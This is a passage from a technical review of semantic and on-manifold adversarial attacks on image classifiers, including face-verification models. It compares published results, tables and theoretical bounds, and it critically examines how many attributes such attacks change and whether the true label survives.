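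Searching the latent codes produced such examples on FONTS, EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On FONTS, the attack slightly moved or rotated the letters. On the real datasets, it made changes such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. The team found these examples significantly harder to obtain than ordinary adversarial examples. Noise can usually fool the classifier with a smaller change to the pixels, and the team gives this as another reason why an unrestricted attack leaves the manifold.

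They then trained five networks of the same design at each of several training set sizes, from 250 to 40,000 images, and attacked them all. As the training set grew, the error on ordinary test images and the success rate of the on-manifold attack fell together. The success rate of ordinary adversarial noise hardly changed. With one type of network, this noise succeeded nearly 100% of the time, however accurate the network was on ordinary test images. The same pattern appeared with other attacks and network designs.

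Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, meaning mistakes on genuine data that the classifier did not see in training. If such an image has a nonzero probability under the data distribution, somebody could eventually photograph or write it, and the classifier would get it wrong without an attacker. They also show that training on these examples can reduce ordinary test error if the generator is good enough.

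A low test error doesn't guarantee that attacks will rarely succeed. Test error is an average over randomly drawn images, while an attacker looks for the worst image near a given one. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of images, an attacker can try 100 variants of a photograph, and errors on the variants are independent. The chance that at least one variant fools the classifier is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Errors on real variants of one photograph are far from independent, so the true figure would differ, but an attacker who searches many variants can still succeed at a rate well above the test error.

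The link between test error and on-manifold success was strongest on FONTS and EMNIST. It was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the generated examples were not close enough to real errors. On CelebA, test error and on-manifold success still fell together, even though the weak generators made most of the altered faces look unrealistic. For these faces, "on-manifold" describes how the search worked more than whether the images resemble genuine ones. The best evidence that adversarial inputs can stay among genuine data therefore comes from letters and digits rather than faces.

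### Do on-manifold attacks succeed more often?

Stutz and colleagues found on-manifold examples harder to obtain, but in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022), Xiao, Yang and colleagues report that approximate on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones. They attacked classifiers for MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) and ImageNet. One attack added noise to the pixels and another changed the latent code of a generator. Some of the classifiers had been adversarially trained on pixel noise. The table gives accuracy under attack, so a lower number means a more successful attack.

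| Dataset | Classifier's training | Accuracy under pixel attack | Accuracy under latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Normal | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Normal | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| ImageNet | Normal | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 38.9% | 7.2% |

The latent attack was far more successful against adversarially trained classifiers on all three datasets. Against normally trained ones, it did slightly better on CIFAR-10 and worse on the other two. The paper's abstract claims higher success on both kinds of classifier, but these figures only partly support that. They mainly show that training against pixel noise gives little protection against changes to the latent code.

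The two papers therefore disagree less than their summaries suggest. Stutz and colleagues based their remark about difficulty mainly on normally trained classifiers for small, simple images. The closest comparison in Xiao and colleagues is the normally trained MNIST classifier, where the pixel attack also did better.

The limits on the attacks also differed. Stutz and colleagues used a fixed latent limit, while Xiao and colleagues set one for each dataset based on the quality of the generated images. On MNIST the limits were 0.3 for pixels and 1 for latent codes, which are not measured in the same units. A latent change of 1 can alter the pixels by much more than 0.3, so a higher success rate may just reflect a looser limit.

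#### Comparing attacks at the same pixel limit

To remove this problem, Xiao and colleagues ran another test with the same pixel limit for both kinds of attack. They calculated the directions in which the training images of each class vary most and least, which are the top and bottom eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. The top directions roughly follow the manifold, and the bottom ones lead away from it. On CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 dimensions, an attack confined to the top 500 directions reduced the accuracy of a normally trained classifier to 12%, and one confined to the bottom 500 reduced it to 22%. An attack that could use all 3,072 directions reduced it to about 5%.

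At an equal pixel limit, changes along common directions of variation did more damage than changes along rare ones, but unrestricted changes did the most. We should expect this ordering, because an unrestricted attack can make any change that a restricted one can. The top 500 directions are also only a crude approximation of the manifold, because adding them in arbitrary amounts can easily produce an image unlike any real photograph.

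The corresponding results for an adversarially trained classifier are harder to interpret. Accuracy was 58.7% or 66.4% when the attack could use only 1,000 directions from one end, but 73.2% under an unrestricted attack. An unrestricted attack with the same limit should never do worse, so either the limits differed or the unrestricted search missed many successful adversarial inputs.

#### A model with a known manifold

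Xiao and colleagues also analyse a model in which the data follow a Gaussian distribution confined to a q-dimensional surface. The loss is the negative log-likelihood, which measures how improbable an input is. An ordinary attack can raise the loss to infinity by moving the input off the surface, where genuine data have zero probability. An on-manifold attack can raise it only by a finite amount, which grows in proportion to q for a fixed penalty on the size of the change. An infinite loss means that the altered input is impossible under the model, but a classifier may still label it correctly. The earlier example of constant background pixels in EMNIST is similar in this respect.

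### What different attacks are allowed to change

None of the experiments described so far limits the change to a few attributes. Stutz and colleagues could alter all ten numbers in their latent code, and Xiao and colleagues also searched the whole code. Other attacks are designed around a single attribute, but only some of them hold everything else fixed.

#### One code at a time

The attack by Wang and colleagues on handwritten digits is similar to the masked search with k = 1. It encodes a digit as 20 numbers and changes one of them. Each number was meant to control a single property, such as line thickness, rotation or the bend in a horizontal stroke.

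To achieve this, the team trained a VAE with two extra penalties. The first discourages statistical dependence among the 20 numbers. The second discourages the code from revealing which digit the image shows. A separate network predicts the digit from the code, and training adjusts the encoder to make those predictions wrong. If this worked perfectly, no change to the code could turn a 7 into a 1. But the decoder needs some information about which digit to draw, so that information must remain somewhere in its input.

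The target was a classifier with 99.1% accuracy on clean digits. An attack on an image counted as successful if at least a tenth of the sampled changes worked. Changing one chosen code succeeded on more than 80% of the images, and on all of them when any single code could be used. Random changes to the whole code succeeded on none, because random sampling is a poor way to search 20 dimensions. A well-designed search over the whole code should do at least as well as changing one code within the same limits, since it can also make every one-code change. The results therefore don't show that changing one code is better than changing all of them.

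Wang and colleagues also found that a change that worked on one image of a 7 could fool the classifier on about 30% of other 7s when applied to the same code. Reusing a change spares the attacker a new search for every image, but it also gives every altered image the same shift, which is when a defender gains most from pooling many images.

Faces needed a much larger code, made up of 256 matrices with 64 × 64 entries each. The attack added the same amount to every entry of one matrix, so it still had only one number to adjust. Wang and colleagues picked out matrices for lighting, smiling, beard and age, and illustrated their effects with example images. Adjusting this one number also changed other parts of the picture, and the altered faces resembled the originals much less than the altered digits did. On a measure of structural similarity where 100 means identical, the digits averaged about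 82 and the faces about 31, well below the paper's default threshold of 52.

#### Blending an image with its edited version

*SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) uses a GAN to add or remove one attribute of a face, such as glasses or blond hair, then looks for an adversarial image between the original and the edited version. The attack targeted face verification models, which decide whether two photographs show the same person, and aimed to make them accept the altered face as a particular other person.

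The team tried two ways of blending. One interpolates the attribute value itself:

c* = αc + (1 − α)c_new,

where c is the original list of attributes, c_new is the edited list, and α is a number from 0 to 1. The attack has a single dial, which might run from no glasses to full glasses. The other method blends the feature maps, the large grids of numbers inside the generator from which it draws the final image:

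f* = β ⊙ f_original + (1 − β) ⊙ f_edited.

Here β has a separate value from 0 to 1 for every entry in the feature map. In a version of the attack for street scenes, the feature map had 1,024 layers of 16 × 16 entries, giving 262,144 values of β to adjust.

With the single dial, the attack succeeded against one of the models for only one of the 1,280 people in the test (0.08%). Blending the feature maps succeeded for 99% to 100% of people. At a stricter setting of the verification model, the single dial never worked, while the best feature map still succeeded 99.45% of the time.

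The version of SemanticAdv that works is therefore not an attribute-constrained perturbation in the sense used here. The attribute determines how the original and edited images differ, but the attack can use any parts of that difference. An image described as "adding glasses" may contain part of a frame, a slight change in skin tone and many small adjustments that match no recognisable property. Qiu and colleagues limit this by penalising sharp differences between neighbouring values of β, which makes the blend smoother but still leaves the attack with many values to adjust instead of one.

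The low success rate of adjusting a single attribute also reflects the difficulty of the task. Adding or removing glasses is unlikely to make someone look like one particular stranger. Joshi and colleagues also adjusted attribute values, but they only had to make a classifier switch from one of two labels to the other.

The choice of attribute still affected the success rate. At the stricter setting, blends based on a slightly open mouth or arched eyebrows succeeded less than half the time, while those based on pale skin or eyeglasses succeeded more often. Qiu and colleagues infer that the face models recognise local shapes more robustly than colours. Another possible explanation is that editing the skin gives the attack more entries to change. Blending can change only those entries where the original and edited feature maps differ, and a skin edit changes most of the face.

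One baseline, which edits an attribute and then adds pixel noise, helps separate the effect of the edit from that of the blending. On a commercial face-verification service that the attack had never queried, a standard pixel attack succeeded 37% of the time, this baseline 47%, and feature-map blending 68%. The edit helped, but the freedom to adjust the feature map seems to have helped more.

#### Diffusion models

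A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in many small steps. Its latent space usually has as many dimensions as the image, so it doesn't provide a short list of attributes to adjust. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks via Diffusion Models* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) presents two attacks that use such a model, with success rates of around 100% in several settings.

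One method adjusts the entire latent representation, the diffusion model's parameters, or both, to change the classifier's output as much as possible while keeping the new image perceptually similar to the original. Adjusting the parameters weakens the argument that the new image stays on the manifold of genuine images, because the generator is no longer the one trained on them.

The other attack does use a mask, but to select regions of the image rather than attributes. It finds the region that most affects the classifier's output and replaces that region's latent values with those from another image. This can change several attributes at once, such as the shape, colour and position of the eyes. If the classifier identifies people, copying the most distinctive part of another person's face may also make the true identity unclear.

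The more recent *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) uses only the VAE from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. It changes the whole latent code to fool one classifier, with a soft penalty on large pixel changes, and then tests the result on others. It needs no attribute labels and does not try to limit how many attributes change. When the attack was optimized to fool ResNet-50, a standard network, its average success rate was 89.9% across nine classifiers, including ResNet-50 itself. The best competing attack reached 83.4%.

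These images did not look genuine. Eight people saw single images and judged whether each was original or modified. They called 91.5% of the clean images original, but only 19.0% of the attack's images, about the same as for one of the study's pixel-noise attacks (19.2%). The study is small, as Shaar and colleagues acknowledge, but the gap between the clean images and the attack's images is too large to dismiss.

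This result is an example of the earlier problem that an image can be within a generator's range but far from genuine data. Shaar and colleagues found that their changes were mainly broad, smooth patterns rather than fine noise, but such changes are not necessarily realistic.

The tests also separate the effect of the VAE from that of the attack. Encoding and decoding images without an attack gave an average success rate of 10.2%, though some of these successes may be mistakes that the classifiers also make on the original images. The Fréchet inception distance compares the features of two sets of images and is 0 for identical sets. It was 35 after encoding and decoding alone and 97 after the full attack, so most of the departure from genuine images came from the attack.

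Methods that produced better images succeeded less often. A basic version of the attack, which did not smooth the latent changes, succeeded 96.8% of the time. Smoothing made the images more similar to the originals but reduced success to 82.0%. DiffAttack, a competing method based on a full diffusion model, did much better with the viewers, who judged 57.0% of its images original, but its average success rate from ResNet-50 was only 51.1%.

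#### Which attacks limit the number of attributes?

The table compares what each search can change and what it relies on to preserve the true label.

| Attack | What the search can change | Limited to few attributes? | Protection for the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stutz and colleagues | All ten latent values | No | A separate generator for each class |
| Xiao and colleagues, latent attack | The whole latent code | No | A generator that receives the label |
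| Wang and colleagues, digits | One of 20 latent values | Yes | Codes trained not to reveal the digit, and similarity to the original |
| Wang and colleagues, faces | One of 256 matrices | Yes, if each matrix controls one property | Similarity to the original |
| Qiu and colleagues, single dial | One attribute value | Yes | Attributes chosen to preserve identity |
| Qiu and colleagues, feature maps | Every entry in a feature map | No | Attributes chosen to preserve identity |
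| Wang and colleagues, diffusion model | The whole latent representation, the model's parameters or an image region | No | Perceptual similarity when adjusting the latent representation or parameters |
| Shaar and colleagues | The whole latent code | No | A soft limit on pixel changes |

### Does the true label survive?

Using a separate generator for each class is the most careful of these protections, but it ensures only that the altered image could be a 5, while the definition requires 5 to be the most probable label. Suppose one measurement distinguishes the digits 5 and 6, averaging 2 for 5s and 0 for 6s, each with a standard deviation of 1. A generator for 5s can reasonably produce a value of 0.5, which is only 1.5 standard deviations below its average. But if the digits are equally common, an image with this value has a 27% chance of being a 5 and a 73% chance of being a 6. A classifier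 that labels the image a 6 is then right, even though the image came from the generator for 5s.

Using one generator for all classes makes altered images more likely to cross into another class. When Stutz and colleagues did this, they reduced the limit on each latent value from 0.3 to 0.1 to compensate, but some of the altered characters still crossed into another class. Training classifiers on these images with their original labels slightly lowered accuracy on clean images, as we would expect if some of the labels had become wrong.

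Even a small pixel change can alter an input's correct label. In an example from the same paper, one class always has the value 0 and the other always has the value ε. Moving an input from 0 to ε makes it a genuine member of the other class, however small ε is. A robustness test that allowed changes of size ε would count it as a failure when the classifier correctly gave the new label. This is rarely a concern with photographs, because genuine classes are usually much further apart than the noise limit, but changes to attributes can be large enough to move an image from one class to another.

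Similarity scores offer even less protection, because they don't measure the property that defines the class. A 7 and a 1 can differ by a single short stroke and still match across most of the image. Wang and colleagues give the example of changing the thickness of a 7 until the classifier labels it a 1. They say an altered digit should look like natural handwriting and fool "both a classifier and human". But if a person also reads the digit as a 1, the classifier has not made a mistake.

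Entanglement makes such changes of label harder to predict, because the mask holds numbers in the code fixed, not the properties that a viewer sees. Making the numbers statistically independent doesn't solve this. Suppose a and b are independent standard normal numbers that control age and smiling. Then (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are also independent standard normal numbers, and a generator can produce the same faces from them, but changing either one changes both age and smile. The penalty on dependence in the attack by Wang and colleagues is the same for both pairs, so it can't by itself ensure that each number controls only one property. To know how many attributes an attack has changed, we have to measure them in the finished image.

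## How does the number of attributes affect success?

An attacker who can change more attributes should never succeed less often, but the benefit depends on the classifier. Changing the glasses may be enough to flip the label if the classifier relies heavily on them, but changing five attributes will rarely be enough if it relies a little on each of 512. The main experiment on faces, from 2019, is mostly consistent with this, though its figures also reflect differences between generators and some failures of the search.

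### One attribute against several

Joshi and colleagues attacked a small neural network that labels faces as male or female. It had three convolutional layers, and they trained it on most of CelebA's roughly 200,000 photographs. They report its accuracy on ordinary test images as 99.7% in the main text and 95.6% in the appendix. They altered 500 randomly chosen test images and counted how many the classifier still labelled correctly.

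Most of the attacks used Fader Networks. A Fader Network has an encoder that turns a photograph into a code and a decoder that rebuilds the photograph from the code and a separate attribute value. During training, another network learns to predict the attribute from the code, and the encoder learns to prevent this. The decoder then has to rely on the separate value to determine, for example, whether to draw glasses, so adjusting that value controls the attribute in the image. CelebA's labels record only whether an attribute is absent or present, but the attack could set the value anywhere from −3 to 3.

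The team tried three ways of changing several attributes. The first used single Fader Networks trained on three attributes jointly, and the second chained single-attribute networks so that each edited the previous one's output. The third used AttGAN, a generator with 13 attributes, whose values were limited to the range −1 to 1. As a baseline, the team tried ten random settings of the attribute values for each photograph and kept the one with the highest loss. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on the altered faces, so a lower number means a more successful attack.

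| Attributes the attack could change | Generator | Accuracy after the search | Accuracy after ten random tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | Fader Network | 52% | 89% |
| Age | Fader Network | 35% | 96% |
| Nose shape | Fader Network | 14% | 90% |
| Glasses, chubbiness, pale skin | Joint Fader Network | 3% | 89% |
| Age, chubbiness, pale skin | Joint Fader Network | 1% | 81% |
| Glasses, age, smile | Joint Fader Network | 3% | 87% |
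| Glasses, age, nose shape | Chained Fader Networks | 18% | 55.6% |
| Age, nose shape, eye shape | Chained Fader Networks | 20% | 93% |
| Glasses, age, pale skin, moustache, hair colour | AttGAN | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| The same five and eyebrows | AttGAN | 39.4% | 40.4% |

Accuracy fell to between 14% and 52% with one attribute, and to between 1% and 3% with three attributes trained jointly. One sentence in the paper's analysis describes single-attribute attacks as more powerful, but this is probably a slip because it contradicts these results and the argument around it.

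The choice of attribute mattered about as much as the number. Changing only the nose left 70 of the 500 faces correctly labelled, while changing only the glasses left 260. The paper has no single-attribute results for chubbiness, pale skin or smiling, so one of these alone might account for most of the joint attacks' success.

The joint networks were also different generators from the single-attribute ones, and Joshi and colleagues found that the joint networks had to be deeper and wider to work. If their attributes were still entangled after training, changing three attributes may have altered more than three properties of the face.

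The team repeated the Fader Network attacks on an age classifier. Its accuracy under attack was 48% to 70% with one attribute, 7% to 28% with three trained jointly, and 30% to 42% with three in a chain. The advantage of three attributes over one is therefore not limited to the gender classifier, although both classifiers had the same design and the same source of training images.

An attack counted as a success when the classifier's answer changed, and the paper reports no check of the true label by human judges. This matters most for attributes that people use to tell men from women. Adding a moustache to a woman's face or greatly changing the nose may also change a viewer's answer. Such changes could account for some of the difference in success between nose shape and glasses.

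### When the search fails

With the same generator and limits, a perfect search would succeed at least as often when it can change more attributes. Yet two results in the table show lower success with more attributes.

The classifier still labelled 18% of the faces correctly when the attack used a chain of three networks to change glasses, age and nose shape, but 14% when it changed nose shape alone. The chain rebuilds the face three times, and Joshi and colleagues report that its errors accumulate and the images become less sharp. The classifier therefore received a different image even when the attribute settings hardly changed. The search also had to adjust three settings at once through all three networks, and it may have missed combinations that would have worked.

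The AttGAN results are harder to explain. With five attributes, accuracy was 70.4% after the search, but only 32.8% with the best of ten random settings. A search that follows the gradient can get stuck where no small step helps, whereas random settings cover the whole range. Joshi and colleagues mention this one exception but don't investigate it.

They do highlight the improvement from five attributes to six, where adding eyebrows lowered accuracy by 31 percentage points. This is the only comparison in the table that adds an attribute and keeps the generator the same. But random settings of five attributes lowered accuracy further (to 32.8%) than the search did with six (39.4%). If both methods used the same range for each attribute, most of the improvement must come from the search working better the second time, and eyebrows may have added little.

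The random settings also help check whether the generators' imperfect reconstruction could explain the search's success. Joshi and colleagues argue that it can't, because the classifier labels most randomly edited faces correctly. This argument is convincing for the single and joint Fader Networks, where accuracy under random settings was 81% to 96%, but it fails for AttGAN, where accuracy was 32.8% and 40.4%.

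The paper shows that the classifier still correctly labelled some single-attribute edits with severe distortions. The team concludes that requiring edits to be semantic makes the attacker's task harder.

### The comparison with pixel noise

Joshi and colleagues also compared their attacks with ordinary pixel attacks. To make the comparison fair, they let the pixel attacks change each value by up to 1.74, the largest change their best multi-attribute attack had made to any value. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so this limit is 87% of the full range, enough to turn any photograph into a plain grey square. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, it is about 222 steps, compared with 4 in the earlier example of the robin.

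The strongest pixel attack, by Carlini and Wagner, reduced accuracy to 0%, compared with 1% for the best three-attribute attack and 14% for the best single-attribute attack. A weaker pixel attack that takes a single large step left accuracy at 91.6%, and its repeated version left it at 26.2%. An attack that rotates and shifts the image left accuracy at 41%.

The paper describes its attacks as comparable to the best pixel attack and better than the others. However, the pixel limit is loose enough to allow an image to be turned into a grey square, so a pixel attack that leaves 91.6% accuracy has mainly failed to exploit the changes allowed. The comparison doesn't show whether changing a few attributes is more or less effective than adding pixel noise that a viewer can't see.

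### A test with random directions

Joshi and colleagues built an artificial problem to study the number of directions separately from the quality of the generator. They shrank one handwritten image of each digit to 10 by 10 pixels and made 500 images by adding random noise. They trained a small network to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and it reached 99.6% accuracy on test images. They then attacked it along k randomly chosen directions in the space of 100 pixel values.

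One attack adds a change to the image:

x̃ = x + UUᵀδ.

The matrix U has k columns, each giving one permitted direction, and UUᵀ removes any part of the change δ that lies outside those directions. The other attack multiplies:

x̃ = U diag(δ) Uᵀx.

It keeps only the image's components along the k directions and rescales each by its own factor. Joshi and colleagues compare this to how a simple generator transforms an image.

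Both attacks lowered accuracy further as k grew, and the additive attack lowered it more than the multiplicative one at every k. Setting negative pixel values to zero afterwards weakened both attacks. The team was surprised that less linear attacks were weaker and left the explanation to later work. Part of the reason may be that multiplication can only rescale what is already in the image, while the additive attack can change the image along directions where it has nothing to rescale.

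The experiment isolates the effect of k better than the face experiments do, but it changes random directions in a 10 by 10 image rather than attributes. Changing one would look like noise to a viewer.

The paper also proves a limit on how often the additive attack can succeed against a simplified classifier. The data come from two bell-shaped clouds with standard deviation σ, one for each class, and the classifier separates them with a flat boundary. Let m be the distance from the centre of a cloud to the boundary, and let c stand for a product of three factors: the limit on each pixel change, the classifier's largest weight on any permitted direction and a constant that depends on those directions. The share of inputs that the attack can turn into errors is then at most

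exp(−(m − kc)² / 2σ²),

provided that m is at least kc. The term kc is a ceiling on how far the attack can push an input towards the boundary.

If m is 3σ and c stays at 0.1σ, the limit is 1.5% for one direction, 14% for ten and 61% for twenty. But c also depends on which directions are permitted, so it would not stay constant as k grew. The paper's text gives the dependence as √k, but the formula and its proof have k.

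This is an upper limit, so an attack with few directions must mostly fail, but an attack with many won't necessarily succeed. The limit is also loose. If an attack moved every input exactly 1σ towards the boundary, the true error rate would be 2.3%, while the formula allows 14%.

The factor k appears because the proof replaces the sum of the classifier's weights on the permitted directions with k times the largest weight, which is accurate only if the weights are all equal. A classifier that relies on only one direction would therefore have the same limit as one that relies on them all, although extra directions would help the attacker only against the second.

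### How far a few attributes have to move

We can calculate the effect of unequal weights exactly for a flat boundary in the latent space. Suppose the code z has 512 attributes, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier's answer depends on the score w·z = w₁z₁ + … + w₅₁₂z₅₁₂. The weight vector w is normal (perpendicular) to the boundary, and we scale it to length 1. An input at distance m from the boundary then changes label when the attacker changes its score by m. An attacker who can change every attribute does this by moving the code a distance m straight towards the boundary.

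Now suppose the attacker may change only some attributes. Let w_S be the list of weights on those attributes. A shift of length ‖s‖ can change the score by at most ‖w_S‖ × ‖s‖, and it reaches this maximum when it changes each permitted attribute in proportion to its weight. The shortest shift that flips the label therefore has length

m / ‖w_S‖.

Suppose an input is one standard deviation from the boundary, so m = 1. If all 512 weights are equal, each is 1/√512, or 0.044. For any five attributes, ‖w_S‖ is then √(5/512), or 0.099, so the attacker needs a shift of length 10.1, which moves each of the five by about 4.5 standard deviations. But if the five attributes carry 80% of the squared weight, ‖w_S‖ is √0.8, or 0.89, and a shift of length 1.1 is enough. If their five weights are equal, each attribute then has to move by only half a standard deviation.

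The same formula gives a success rate. Suppose the boundary passes through the centre of the codes, so that each label covers half the inputs, and the attacker may use any shift up to length 2. The attack flips an input's label if the input is within 2‖w_S‖ of the boundary, and the fraction of inputs this close is 2Φ(2‖w_S‖) − 1.

| Permitted attributes | Share of squared weight | Shift needed from one standard deviation away | Labels that a shift of length 2 can flip |
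|---|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 100% | 1.0 | 95% |
| 128 with equal weights | 25% | 2.0 | 68% |
| 50 with equal weights | 9.8% | 3.2 | 47% |
| 5 with equal weights | 1.0% | 10.1 | 16% |
| 1 with equal weights | 0.2% | 22.6 | 7% |
| 5 that carry most of the weight | 80% | 1.1 | 93% |

Changing fewer attributes makes an attack much less likely to succeed when the weights are equal, as in the earlier example with 16 attributes, but it makes almost no difference when a few attributes carry most of the weight and the attack still changes those.

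Real weights probably fall somewhere in between. If the 512 weights follow a bell curve and the attacker picks the attributes with the five largest, those five carry about 8% of the squared weight and need a shift of about 3.5. Picking these attributes helps a great deal, but the shift is still more than three times as long as the unrestricted one.

A longer shift is also easier to detect. By the total variation distance formula given earlier, a detector that knows the shift's direction is right about 71% of the time when the shift has length 1.1, and almost always when it has length 10.1. An attack on five attributes can therefore succeed and be hard to detect only if the model relies heavily on those five.

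A changed input is an adversarial example only if the model also relies on the changed attributes more than it should. For example, an attacker can exploit the mistakes of a face classifier that relies mostly on glasses, but a classifier that relies mostly on the features people use to tell men from women may be right to change its answer when those features change.

### If any direction is allowed

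The example assumes a flat boundary, but part of the result holds for boundaries of any shape. The earlier figure of over 80% for a shift of length 2 comes from a general formula that Fawzi and colleagues proved in 2018. If no label covers more than half the inputs, a shift of length r or less can change the label of at least

1 − √(π/2) e^(−r²/2)

of them. For r = 2 this is 83%. The result needs no assumption about how smoothly the generator turns codes into images.

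The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If a boundary divides the latent space into two regions that each hold half the codes, the inequality implies that the fewest codes lie within any given distance of the boundary when it is flat. A code's position measured at right angles to a flat boundary is a single number that follows a bell curve, so 95% of codes lie within a distance of 2 from the boundary, whether they have ten attributes or ten thousand. For a boundary of any other shape, at least 95% of codes lie that close.

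For two equally common labels, the more exact version of the theorem gives 95%, as in the first row of the table, rather than 83%. More labels make the attack easier. With ten equally common labels, a shift of length 1 can change the label of at least 89% of inputs, compared with 68% for two.

This is weaker evidence than it looks that attacks in the latent space must succeed, because the theorem allows changes to every attribute and includes correct changes of label.

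If the attacker may change only glasses and the classifier ignores glasses, no shift will change the label, however long it is. The theorem can still apply to a few attributes if we hold all the others fixed. Suppose that, among faces that match in everything else, varying the permitted attributes over their usual range gives no label more than half the time. Then the 83% figure applies to those faces, even if the attacker may change only one attribute. But this condition requires the classifier's answer to depend very strongly on the permitted attributes. For most faces, an ordinary change of glasses or smile would have to matter about as much as everything else in the picture.

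Every change of label may even be correct. If a classifier always agrees with a careful human judge, the theorem still applies to it. A shift of length 2 can then change its label for at least 83% of inputs, but none of the altered images is an adversarial example. Fawzi and colleagues point out that their results would apply to human vision if natural images came from a smooth generator with many latent dimensions.

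#### A version that counts only errors

*Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) objects that the earlier theory requires examples of different classes to be close together in the latent space, and so can't describe images whose classes lie on separate surfaces. This objection applies mainly to the version of the theorem that measures changes in the image. The version for latent codes still holds for such images, but a generator that covers separate surfaces has to jump from one to another, so a small change in the code could produce a completely different image.

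Their own theorem gives each class a separate generator and counts an altered image as a success only if the classifier's answer differs from the true label of that altered image. The result depends on how many mistakes the classifier already makes. If it is wrong on a share e of a class, the inputs that a shift of length r can turn into errors make up at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) + r)

of that class, where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into a position on the bell curve. Zhang and colleagues state the result for distances between images and use the smoothness of each generator to convert them, but this simpler form for latent codes follows from the same inequality.

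With an initial error of 5%, a shift of length 1 can cause errors on at least 26% of inputs, and a shift of length 2 on at least 64%. With an initial error of 0.3%, which the face study's main text reports for its classifier, the figures are 4% and 23%. For a perfect classifier, both figures would be zero because there are no errors to find. The guarantee is therefore much weaker than the earlier theorem's 83%, but it refers to real mistakes. It is consistent with Stutz and colleagues' finding that on-manifold attacks succeed less often as test error falls.

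Zhang and colleagues still allow a shift in any direction. An attacker limited to a few attributes may be unable to reach the inputs that the classifier gets wrong, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that changing only glasses or a smile will fool it. Zhang and colleagues also found that the best trained classifiers were far less robust than their theory permits. The geometry of the latent space therefore doesn't explain most of the classifiers' weakness, and better training could in principle remove some of it.

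### Searching all coordinates or one at a time

Designers of newer attacks often treat a small latent space as an obstacle. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* argues this for attackers who see only the classifier's label. With few directions available, the generator may be unable to produce an image that both fools the classifier and stays close enough to the original. The attacker can then make tens of thousands of queries looking for one.

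Its remedy is to generate one image from the original code and one from the altered code, then add the difference between them to the original photograph. The paper claims that this expands the search from k dimensions, where k is the number of values in the latent code, to as many as 2k. However, its theorem proves only that the set of all such differences has at most 2k dimensions. For any one photograph the original code is fixed, so the attacker can still vary only the k values of the altered code. The method's clearer advantage is that it keeps fine detail that the generator would have lost.

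Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence about dense and sparse searches in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*. They attacked eleven image classifiers through the latent representation of Stable Diffusion, using 1,000 photographs from ImageNet. The attacker could see the classifier's probabilities but not its internals. The attack runs image generation back five steps, then runs those steps forward again while adjusting the latent values. Each adjustment could change a latent value by at most 0.1.

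The team compared six search methods, which differ in how many latent values they change at a time. ZOsignSGD and NES change all the values by small random amounts and estimate a good direction from how the probabilities respond. SignHunter also changes every value in each query, but determines only whether to raise or lower it. Bandits improves a running estimate of the direction from one query to the next. Square changes a square block of values, and SimBA changes a single value at a time. Both keep a change only if it helps.

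The table gives the average accuracy of the eleven classifiers, which was 89.4% on the original images. The last column gives LPIPS, which measures perceptual difference from the original and is 0 for identical images.

| Search | Accuracy with up to 360 queries | Accuracy with up to 720 queries | LPIPS with up to 720 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOsignSGD | 21.3% | 12.1% | 0.107 |
| NES | 24.2% | 12.6% | 0.108 |
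| SignHunter | 22.5% | 14.3% | 0.148 |
| Bandits | 26.6% | 16.7% | 0.141 |
| Square | 37.7% | 24.1% | 0.111 |
| SimBA | 79.6% | 70.8% | 0.079 |

The methods that changed all the values at once were by far the most successful. Changing one value at a time left most images correctly labelled, even with the larger number of queries.

Part of this difference comes from the limited number of queries. The latent representation has thousands of values, so a method that tests them one at a time can't try them all in 720 queries. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion in favour of dense searches to the query budgets they tested. SimBA also keeps every change that helps, so its final image may differ from the original in many values, and its poor result doesn't measure how often an attack that may change only one value would succeed.

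The limit on the size of the change also favoured dense searches, because it applied to each value separately. Changing 100 values by 0.1 each gives a shift of length 1, while changing 10,000 gives a shift of length 10. A comparison at equal length would be fairer to the sparse methods, but the study doesn't include one.

The images from SimBA stayed closest to the originals, partly because the attack was less successful and the measure includes images on which it found few useful changes. Among the more successful methods, changing more values at once did not necessarily make the images worse. ZOsignSGD had a lower LPIPS than Square and left accuracy half as high. All six methods had Fréchet inception distances between 57.6 and 62.7, compared with 57.8 for the original images and 72.0 for the strongest competing attack, which was developed on other classifiers and left 17.7% accuracy.

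The size of the change affected success more than image quality. In a separate test of ZOsignSGD on two of the classifiers, raising the limit on each adjustment from 0.02 to 0.1 lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 22.4%, while the Fréchet distance rose only from 57.7 to 59.9. Steering the image towards the classifier's second-choice label strengthened the attack further, leaving an average accuracy of 6.1% across all eleven classifiers, but raised the distance to 67.4. Chen and colleagues warn that this steering can introduce features of the competing class, so some of the extra successes may have changed the image's true label.

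As with other diffusion models, these latent values are not recognisable attributes. The study is good evidence that a search with few queries should change many latent values at once, but it provides little evidence of how an attack on one meaningful attribute would compare with an attack on five.

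## Do people notice the change?

People usually still recognise what an altered image shows, but they can often tell that it isn't genuine. Most of the success rates in the last section were based only on the classifier's answers, so they don't measure how many of the images kept their true label or how many viewers would have taken for genuine.

Researchers have tested viewers in three main ways. In a label test, people say what the image shows. In a realism test, they judge whether a single image is genuine. In a pair test, they see an altered image next to a genuine one and pick out the altered one.

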